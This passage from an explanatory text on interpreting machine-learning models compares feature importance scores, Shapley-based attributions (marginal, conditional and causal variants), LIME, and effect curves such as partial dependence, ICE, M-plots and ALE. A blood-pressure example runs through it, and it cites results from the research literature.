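Here f₋ⱼ is the model that the same algorithm produces without feature j. The score measures how much accuracy the hospital would lose if it stopped collecting this feature, not how much the existing model relies on it. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the score compares two models, so it describes the algorithm that produced both.

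Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model and the formula for permutation importance, but draws each replacement value from cases with the same values of the other features. For example, a patient's new dose would come from patients with the same salt intake and blood pressure, so the altered records remain realistic. The score measures how much the model relies on information that only this feature provides.

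The table gives the scores for the blood-pressure example, each as a difference in mean squared error. The fourth row shows how much a model trained on a single feature improves on always predicting the average.

| Score | Salt S | Blood pressure B | Drug dose D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
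| Training on the feature alone | 2.56 | 4 | 4.17 |
| True effect on Y of raising it by one | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

The conditional scores are twice the retraining scores. Hooker and Mentch prove that this is approximately true for linear models in general. Retraining without a feature removes only the information it adds to the other features. Conditional permutation also replaces the feature with a random value, and the original model uses that value as if it were real information. The dose ranks first in all four rows of scores. Avoiding extrapolation makes the patients realistic, but the dose still predicts severity because it is a consequence of severity.

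Both remedies take more work than shuffling, because retraining requires a new model for each feature and conditional permutation requires a model of how each feature depends on the rest. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for computing importance scores, describes options for modeling this dependence. Assuming a multivariate normal distribution is fast but works only for numerical features, while a method based on random forests also handles categorical features but needs more time and memory. If the model of the dependence is poor, the redrawn cases can again be unrealistic.

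Features that share information also get low scores under both remedies, because a model can use one in place of the other. Leaving blood pressure out of the example raises the error by 0.21 and leaving the dose out raises it by 0.5, but leaving both out raises it by 1.94, from 0.5 to 2.44. Someone who dropped both features because each scored low would lose far more accuracy than expected. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features both individually and together.

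The choice of score can change the conclusions on real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained forests to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature was among the important features under ordinary permutation but ranked low when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst choosing features by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature instead of the year.

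### What a nonzero score establishes

A feature can be associated with the target in at least two senses. It may carry information about the target by itself, as salt does, or it may add information to what all the other features provide, which salt does not. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out which scores support which conclusion.

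A nonzero permutation score establishes neither. In their counterexample, the target is random noise with variance 1, x₂ is an exact copy of an unrelated feature x₁, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂, which is always zero, the best possible prediction. When x₁ is shuffled, the two no longer cancel and the squared error rises from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets a score of 2 although it is unrelated to the target. The same thing happened in a model they trained on 7,000 simulated cases. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the target, and both received nonzero scores. A nonzero score does imply an association with the target if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same target value, but that assumption is rarely realistic.

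A nonzero conditional score means that the feature adds information beyond the other features, provided that the redrawn values come from the correct distribution. A nonzero retraining score means the same if both models are the best possible for their features. To find out whether a feature is informative by itself, the analyst can train a model on that feature alone, though Ewald and colleagues consider a direct statistical test of independence simpler.

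A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a real association, or using the association may not reduce the chosen measure of error. Suppose a feature affects only how widely the outcomes scatter around their average. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the best model ignores the feature and the feature's score is zero, even though the feature is quite informative about the risk of an extreme outcome. A zero conditional score rules out such an association only if the model correctly predicts the target's full probability distribution and the analyst measures error with cross-entropy.

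An example in the *xplainfi* paper shows how far practice can depart from these rules. Burk and colleagues generated 5,000 cases with the target 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. The feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no influence of its own, and x₄ was pure noise. In a random forest, permutation gave x₂ a score of 0.15, against 6.67 for x₁ and 1.82 for x₃. A conditional test correctly found no significant importance for x₂ or x₄. Retraining gave x₄ a score of only 0.004, but the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³³, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of importance.

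The retrained forest was probably not the best possible one. By default, the number of features the forest software tries at each split is the square root of the total, rounded down. This is two when there are four features but only one when there are three, so removing even a useless feature changes how the forest learns. Hooker and Mentch mention a variant that avoids this by shuffling the feature and retraining, which keeps the number of features the same.

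None of these scores establishes a causal effect, as Burk and colleagues state. Ewald and colleagues give the example of symptoms, which can be strongly associated with a disease even though treating them does not cure it. The dose in the blood-pressure example passes the strictest of these tests for association. It adds information that salt and blood pressure do not contain, and would still do so with unlimited data and a perfect model.

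### A number for a pair of features

Some statistics describe two features together. The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, measures how strongly two features interact in a model. It uses partial dependence, the average prediction when the analyst sets a feature to a given value in every case. As Molnar and colleagues explain, if two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones. The H-statistic measures the remainder:

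H² = variance of (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ) ÷ variance of PDⱼₖ

PDⱼₖ is the average prediction for each pair of values, and PDⱼ and PDₖ are the average predictions for each feature's values separately. For f = B + 0.5D, H² is zero for every pair because the model only adds the features' effects. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent standard normal features, the joint function has a variance of 3. The product term contributes 1 of that variance and is missed by the separate curves, so H² is one third. For the product of two fair coin flips coded as −1 and 1, H² is 1 because all the variance comes from the interaction.

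H² is a proportion, so a pair of features that hardly affects the predictions can still have a high value. Computing it also requires setting features to values regardless of the others, which leads to the same extrapolation as shuffling. The result describes an interaction in the model, which can contain a product of two drug doses even if the drugs don't affect each other in the body.

### Uncertainty and false positives

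An importance score varies with the random shuffles, the test cases and the training data. Repeating the shuffles accounts only for the variation from shuffling. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm, and to the best possible predictor of the target. A hospital checking a model it already uses can keep that model fixed and compute an interval for the score from the test cases. A researcher studying a disease has to retrain on different samples, because another sample might have produced a model that uses other features.

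Retraining usually uses repeated subsamples of one dataset. These overlap, so their scores vary less than scores from new patients would, and an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow. Burk and colleagues offer a correction that widens the interval, though they say its coverage is still imperfect. In their simulation, x₂ had a permutation importance of 0.0011 in a boosted-tree model, measured as the drop in the share of variance explained, with a corrected interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017. The interval excludes zero although x₂ has no influence on the target. A permutation score can show only that the algorithm uses a feature, and this interval shows that it consistently makes some use of x₂.

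Another problem is that testing many features makes a false positive likely. At the 5% level, each test of an unimportant feature has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 50 such features and independent tests, Molnar and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. The expected number is 2.5. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.001.

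Molnar and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which two features determined the target and up to 998 others were noise. They trained forests of 500 trees and used a test called PIMP, which repeatedly shuffles the target, retrains the model, and records the importance scores that arise when no feature is related to the target. As they added features, the number of noise features that passed the test grew considerably without correction but only modestly with the Bonferroni correction, and the corrected test still found both real features every time. The correction makes weak features easier to miss, so in exploratory work researchers often prefer to limit the expected share of false positives among the features they select. No such correction would have helped with the noise feature x₄ above, whose p-value of 2 × 10⁻³³ was already corrected. The tests had correctly detected a difference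 between two forests, but the feature's information did not cause that difference.

### Equally good models

Even with unlimited data, we may learn little about the features in general from one model's importance scores, because other models may predict almost as well while using the features differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

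Fisher and colleagues measure how much a feature's importance can vary among good models. They choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error exceeds that of the reference by no more than a chosen tolerance. They then report the feature's lowest and highest permutation importance across the set, a range they call model class reliance. Analysts can drop a feature with little loss of accuracy if even its highest importance is low, but every good model in the class relies heavily on a feature whose lowest importance is high.

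In the blood-pressure example, with f as the reference and a tolerance of 0.25, linear models with an error of up to 0.75 count as good. The model 0.47S + 0.71D has an error of 0.71, so it qualifies. Its permutation scores are 0.43 for salt, 0 for blood pressure and 6.0 for the dose, compared with 0, 2 and 3 for f. So f relies on blood pressure but not salt, and the other model does the reverse. Both rely on the dose, as does every other good model, because without the dose the error is at least 1. Fisher and colleagues hope that some well-performing models work similarly to the process that generated the data, but here all the good models rely on the dose, the one feature that has no effect on the disease.

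The range is more useful for questions about prediction. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a reoffending score whose proprietary formula they could not inspect. Using public criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they searched a broad class of flexible models for those that predicted the COMPAS score well, and measured how much these models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The method also requires finding the highest and lowest reliance across the whole set of good models. They could do this for linear and kernel-based models but describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

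## What does a breakdown of one prediction into feature contributions say?

Importance scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, but a patient or a loan applicant is more likely to ask about one prediction. Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, assign each feature a number for that prediction. One patient in the blood-pressure example has salt intake S = 1, blood pressure B = 1 and drug dose D = 4. The model f = B + 0.5D predicts a severity of 3 for this patient, and its average prediction is 0.

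### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple linear model. It makes many altered copies of the case, gets the complicated model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Since f is already linear, a fit to the raw feature values returns its weights, 0, 1 and 0.5, for every patient.

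If the model is curved, the coefficients depend on how far the copies spread. Suppose the prediction is x³ and the case is at x = 0. Copies spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 give a slope of 0.006, while copies spread evenly between −2 and 2 give a slope of 2.4. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood, so the user has to decide which neighbourhood matters.

A LIME coefficient shows how fast the prediction changes for inputs close to the patient's. It does not show how much of the predicted 3 comes from the dose, which Shapley values are meant to measure.

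### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who else is present. Attribution methods treat the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. A coalition T is a set of features whose values are known, and the value function v(T) is the prediction expected from those features alone. The contribution of feature j is:

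φⱼ = sum, over all coalitions T without j, of [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)]

Here n is the number of features and |T| is the number in the coalition T. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in T come before j if the features are added in random order. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when j is added to T. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when j is added, over all possible orders.

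This averaging splits the credit for an interaction among the features involved. Suppose a model predicts the product of two fair coin flips, coded as 1 and −1, and both flips are 1. Knowing one flip leaves the expected product at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1. The flip revealed second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each flip a Shapley value of 0.5.

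Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the contributions must add up to the total, and a member who never changes the earnings must get nothing. The proof applies to any value function, so an analyst cannot use it to choose one for a model.

### Filling in the unknown features

A model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must decide how to fill in the ones outside the coalition. The marginal version draws them from all patients, ignoring what the known features suggest about them. The conditional version draws them only from patients who share the known values. For the patient in the example, the two versions give these values of v:

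| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3.33 |
| S, B | 1 | 2 |
| S, D | 2 | 3.30 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 |
| S, B, D | 3 | 3 |

If we know only that the dose is 4, the marginal version uses the average blood pressure of all patients, which is 0, and gets 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The conditional version uses the average for patients on a dose of 4, which is 1.33, and gets 1.33 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.33.

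The conditional contribution of salt follows from the six possible orders:

- Salt arrives first in two orders and raises v from 0 to 1.6 each time.
- It arrives after blood pressure alone in one order and changes nothing, because v stays at 2.
- It arrives after the dose alone in one order and lowers v by 0.03. A dose of 4 suggests a salt intake of 1.07, so learning that the intake is only 1 slightly lowers the expected blood pressure.
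- It arrives last in two orders and changes nothing.

The average is (1.6 + 1.6 + 0 − 0.03 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.58 for blood pressure and 1.89 for the dose. In the marginal version, the contributions are 0 for salt, 1 for blood pressure and 2 for the dose. For any linear model, a marginal contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

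Both lists add up to 3. In every order, the changes add up to the difference between the average prediction, 0, and the patient's prediction, 3, and averaging over the orders preserves this sum. The versions differ only in the steps between these two predictions.

Neither list shows the true effects. Changing salt from its average to this patient's value raises the severity by 1.6, changing blood pressure raises it by 2, and changing the dose has no effect. The marginal version assigns salt zero because f does not use it. The conditional version assigns salt some credit because salt carries information about blood pressure and dose, but the dose still gets the most. The true effects add up to 3.6 because salt works through blood pressure, so the sum counts part of the effect twice. A list that adds up to 3 therefore cannot contain them all.

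### The SHAP software and its dot plot

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It usually estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them in full, because 20 features already form more than a million coalitions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions. For each one, KernelSHAP keeps the patient's values for the features in the coalition, fills in the others from rows of the dataset, and averages the model's predictions. It then fits a linear model that predicts these averages from which features each coalition contains, giving the most weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. The linear model's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

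This procedure computes the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. The package also has a method for tree-based models. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal SHAP* that one variant of this method can account for dependence between features, but its estimates are biased. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" on a chart which version produced the numbers.

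SHAP's dot plot summarises many predictions at once. Each feature has a row, and each patient has one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's contribution to that patient's prediction, and its colour shows whether the patient's value is high or low. In the blood-pressure example, a marginal dot plot would have all the salt dots at zero. The dose dots would spread the widest, with high doses on the right. The average size of a contribution would be 0.98 for the dose and 0.80 for blood pressure. In a conditional plot, the salt dots would spread out too, and their contributions would average about 0.46 in size.

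*True to the Model or True to the Data?* plots feature contributions for a linear model that uses age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, with data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model, so it got no credit in the marginal plot, but it did in the conditional plot because it is correlated with features in the model. In the marginal plot, higher blood pressure also lowered the predicted risk. This effect reflects one weight in a model that also contains age, and taking it as medical advice would be an example of the Table 2 fallacy.

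### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the model's output, regardless of how the real features affect each other. Changing one input leaves the others unchanged, so the average over the others should ignore their dependence on it. Many papers therefore call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The intervention is on the model's inputs, and Janzing and colleagues state that their argument does not concern causes outside the computer.

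The main example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, applied to data in which the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each feature, although the model ignores x₂. The marginal version assigns 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so it is better for finding out which inputs the model uses.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the versions on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement, and the marginal version had smaller errors. But for linear models, they measured errors against each feature's weight times its distance from average, which is the marginal Shapley value. The test therefore shows only that the software computes this value well. Their case that it is the right value to compute depends on the argument about inputs.

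Defenders of the conditional version object that the marginal one makes the model extrapolate, as shuffling a feature does. They also point out that scientists often care more about the data than about one model. If two genes carry nearly the same information, a model may use only one of them, and the marginal version assigns the other a contribution of zero.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* supports each side with an experiment. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Hypothetical applicants changed up to ten of their features to the average value, in the order that Shapley values suggested. The order from marginal Shapley values lowered the predicted risk much faster than the order from conditional ones. That order helps an applicant who wants a different decision from this model, but the experiment did not measure whether the changes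 would make anyone more likely to repay.

The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes' values plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear model whose training sets many weights to zero. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Marginal values worked about as well as conditional ones after the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

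Readers may take "true to the data" to mean more than the second experiment showed. No gene in the simulation was a consequence of the drug response, so a gene could be informative only by causing the response or correlating with a cause. Medical records also contain consequences of the disease, such as the dose in the blood-pressure example, and the conditional version gives them credit too.

### Breakfast and diabetes

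Martin and Haufe show how misleading this can be with only two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The measurement follows this equation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but the Shapley values of carbohydrate are mostly negative for patients who ate a lot of it, so a dot plot would seem to show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

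The equation implies that the log odds of diabetes are 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 109.3). For a patient with a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes is 87% if the carbohydrate intake was 40, 21% if it was 60, and 1% if it was 80. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider, so when a large breakfast explains the high reading, the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes.

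For the patient whose breakfast carbohydrate was 80, the Shapley value of carbohydrate is about −0.08, the average of two changes. Adding carbohydrate first leaves the probability at 15%, and adding it after glucose lowers the probability from 18% to 1%. The Shapley value correctly describes the prediction, and a good model should use the information about breakfast. Switching to the marginal version would not help. The contribution would still be negative for large breakfasts, because the model subtracts 0.4 × carbohydrate from the glucose reading.

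Examining each feature alone would avoid colliders but would miss combinations such as the product of two coin flips. Martin and Haufe instead change how the other features enter the calculation. Their cc-Shapley values, short for causal context Shapley values, replace the difference in the formula with this one:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(T)] − E[Y | do(T)]

The term do(T) means an intervention on the features in T, while the analyst only observes Xⱼ. If a doctor set the patient's glucose with an infusion, the analyst could infer nothing about breakfast or diabetes from its level. Learning the carbohydrate intake would then leave the probability of diabetes at 15%, so carbohydrate gets zero credit. Glucose keeps its credit, including the part it gains from correcting for breakfast.

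The same method corrected a wrong sign in a second simulation, in which a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes and also affected two blood measurements. Diabetes affected both measurements too, so ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective. The cc-Shapley values for a high body mass index were positive.

With these corrections, the contributions no longer need to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the breakfast patient above, they are 0 for carbohydrate and −0.06 for glucose, while the model's prediction is 0.14 below average. The method also requires a correct causal graph (a diagram of which variable causes which) and assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the variables in the graph.

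### Other Shapley values with causal knowledge

Several earlier methods also use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values (Christopher Frye and colleagues, 2020) average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, and can work with partial knowledge of the causal order. Causal Shapley values (Tom Heskes and colleagues, 2020) set the known features by intervention in the world and average the model's prediction over the resulting changes in the other features. Do-Shapley values (Yonghan Jung and colleagues, 2022) average the real target instead of the prediction. The last two methods require a causal graph, and do-Shapley values also require the target's place in it.

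In the blood-pressure example the causal graph is known, so it is possible to compare all the versions for the same patient.

| Version | Salt S | Blood pressure B | Drug dose D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.89 | 3 |
| Asymmetric | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 3 |
| do-Shapley | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.89 | 3.89 |
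| True effect of moving the feature from its average to the patient's value | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | – |

Only do-Shapley gives the dose a value of zero. It gives salt 0.8, which is half of salt's true effect, because salt gets no credit in the orders where blood pressure is added first. No matter how much causal knowledge goes into it, a Shapley value is a feature's share of a total, which differs from the effect of changing that feature. cc-Shapley gives the dose as much credit as the conditional version does. Martin and Haufe intend their method to credit any feature that is informative about the target, including features that the target causes.

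In the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe find that do-Shapley values are zero for both features, because neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values still make carbohydrate look protective, because they explain the model, which uses it that way. A version of the asymmetric values using the real target gives the expected answer in this example, but Martin and Haufe object that it treats mediators inconsistently.

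Ng and colleagues try to do without expert knowledge. Their method, Causal SHAP (distinct from causal Shapley values), uses statistical independence tests to infer a causal graph from the data, then estimates the strength of each causal link. It gives more weight to features with larger estimated effects and rescales the contributions so that they add up to the prediction.

Data alone often cannot determine the causal graph. In the blood-pressure example, salt affects blood pressure, which affects severity, which affects the dose. Three other graphs imply the same independences, including one in which every arrow is reversed and the dose causes the severity. Because all the variables are normal and the relationships linear, even unlimited data would not be enough to identify the right graph. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that doctors prescribe after the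 diagnosis.

Some questions about a single decision require even more knowledge. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without looking at her score. SHAP divides responsibility for the rejection about equally between her gender and her credit.

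Urbaniak and colleagues attribute this result to SHAP's reliance on correlation, but it also occurs when the features are independent. Suppose half of the applicants are men and half have good credit, independently. The average approval rate is 25%, and knowing either Alice's gender or her credit lowers it to zero, so each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.125. A bank that checked credit first would make the same decisions and get the same Shapley values, so we can't tell from the inputs and outputs which check Alice failed. Urbaniak and colleagues' proposed method identifies her gender as the cause, but it needs a full probabilistic model of the decision process that can simulate what would have happened otherwise.

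### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods differed on the top features, their order or the signs of their contributions. All but one thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

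Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both. They compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

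The interviews cover a small group and rely on memory, but methods can easily disagree even when neither makes an error. For the patient with a dose of 4, LIME returns 1 for blood pressure and 0.5 for dose, while the marginal Shapley values are 1 and 2. Both methods give the third feature 0. They rank blood pressure and dose in opposite order, so their rank agreement for the top two features is zero. LIME shows that blood pressure has the larger effect per unit, and the Shapley values show that this patient's unusually high dose accounts for more of the prediction. The user can choose between the methods by deciding which of these facts matters.

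*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes another approach, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement between two methods is not evidence that either one answers the user's question.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An applicant who sees that income contributed positively to a prediction may conclude that a higher income would raise it further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

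- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's contribution is what the method would give it for its own function alone.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. LIME is not complete. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense if the features are dependent. For example, salt gets 0.53 even though f contains no function of salt. The theorem therefore does not apply to LIME or conditional SHAP.

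The user in the theorem wants to know how the prediction behaves when one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value, and must choose between two possibilities using only the attribution. The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies beyond that distance. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks are.

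Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the two possibilities satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case probabilities, across all models in the class, of correctly identifying each possibility when it is true. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination of the two than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

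The proof shows that a model can have any behaviour near the patient together with any attribution. In the simplest case, the model has one feature, and completeness makes its contribution equal to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline cases. Suppose the prediction for the patient is 1 and almost all the baseline cases are far away. If the model predicts 0 for them, the contribution is about 1, and if it predicts 2, the contribution is about −1. In either case, the prediction can rise or fall near the patient.

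The running example shows the same problem. For a patient with average blood pressure, the marginal contribution of blood pressure is 0, but raising it by one still raises the prediction by one. For a patient with a dose of −1 (one unit below average), the contribution of dose is −0.5, although a higher dose would raise the prediction. In a linear model, the analyst can usually recover the weight by dividing the contribution by the feature's distance from its average, but this correction isn't possible for a rich class of models.

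*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. That differs from what the theorem claims, since SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity. The theorem also doesn't imply that every SHAP value is misleading or that all attribution methods fail. For example, the gradient, which is the slope of the model at the patient's exact values, shows whether the prediction responds to sufficiently small changes. The theorem concerns only the model's behaviour, so a method to which it didn't apply could still be wrong about the world.

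To test whether the worst-case result matters for the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would increase the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

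One study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Recomputing the estimate without each criterion would test this directly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a different impossibility result. For very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, one number per feature cannot represent how the function works. The paper also proves that scoring groups of features can work in cases where scoring each feature separately does not.

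## What do feature effect curves show?

Running a model at many values of one feature gives a series of predictions, which analysts usually draw as a curve. The curve can show, for example, that predicted risk falls up to a certain blood pressure and then rises, which a single number cannot show and is easy to miss in a table. The four common kinds of curve differ in which cases enter the calculation at each value and in whether the analyst averages predictions or differences between predictions.

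### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for blood pressure, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose a grid of blood pressures.
2. Give every patient in the dataset the first value on the grid, and leave the rest of each record as it is.
3. Run the model on the altered records and average the predictions.
4. Repeat this for the other values and join the points.

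As a formula, with X₋ⱼ for the features other than j:

PDⱼ(x) = E[f(x, X₋ⱼ)]

The height of the curve at x is the average prediction if every patient had the value x. In the blood-pressure example, f = B + 0.5D and the average dose is 0, so the curve for blood pressure is a straight line with slope 1, the curve for the dose has slope 0.5, and the curve for salt is flat. Evenly spaced grid values can fall in gaps that contain no patients, for instance between the ordinary values and a few outliers, so Molnar and colleagues recommend quantiles or randomly drawn observed values.

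Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their individual conditional expectation plot has one curve per patient:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, the other features of patient i)

The height of a patient's curve at x is the model's prediction for that patient if the feature had the value x. The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual curves. For f, the individual curves for blood pressure are parallel lines with slope 1, and a patient's line is higher or lower depending on the dose. Parallel curves mean that the feature does not interact with any other feature in the model.

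When the curves start at very different heights, it is hard to see whether they are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues address this with centred plots and derivative plots. A centred plot subtracts from each curve its height at a reference value, so all the curves start from the same point. A derivative plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height.

They tried both on a random forest that predicts the median home price in Boston census tracts. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was almost flat. In the centred plot, the curves fanned out because the predicted price rose with age in some tracts and fell in others, and the differences reached about 14% of the range of prices. The derivative plot showed that the curves began to diverge at an age of about 60. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a reason, since the predicted price tended to rise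 with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

Individual curves become hard to read in large datasets because the lines cover one another, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Each curve also covers the feature's whole range, including values that are impossible for the patient it represents.

### Using only realistic cases

Giving every patient the same blood pressure creates records that a hospital would never see, which is the extrapolation problem already familiar from shuffling. The conditional-mean plot, or M-plot, avoids this. At each value x, the analyst averages the model's predictions only for the patients whose real value is close to x:

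Mⱼ(x) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = x]

The height of an M-plot's curve at a given feature value is the average prediction for patients who have roughly that value. The M stands for "marginal", which is confusing because M-plots use the conditional distribution, while partial dependence plots use the marginal one.

The M-plot for salt has a slope of 1.6, although f does not use salt. On average, patients who eat one unit more salt have a blood pressure 0.8 higher and receive a dose 1.6 higher, so the model predicts 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.6 more for them. The plot describes the patients' predictions correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that the model uses salt. The slope for blood pressure is 2, of which 1 comes from the higher dose that patients with higher blood pressure receive. The slope for the dose is 0.83, because patients with a dose one unit higher have a blood pressure a third of a unit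 higher on average.

*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a chapter in an older edition of Molnar's textbook, gives a similar case. If a model predicts a house's value from the number of rooms alone, the M-plot for living area still rises, because larger houses have more rooms. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, writes that she knows of no scientific recommendation in favour of M-plots. This judgment is fair when the plots are meant to show how a model uses its inputs. In the blood-pressure example, the M-plot slopes for salt and blood pressure equal their true effects on severity, because nothing confounds these two features and f is the best possible predictor. But the slope for the dose is 0.83 although its true effect is zero, and nothing in the plots distinguishes the dose from the other two features.

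Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects, which also stay close to real cases but average differences instead of predictions. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end of the interval and again with it at the lower end, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
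3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

With ever narrower intervals, the differences become slopes and the sum becomes an integral, which starts at z₀, near the feature's lowest value:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz from z₀ to x, minus a constant

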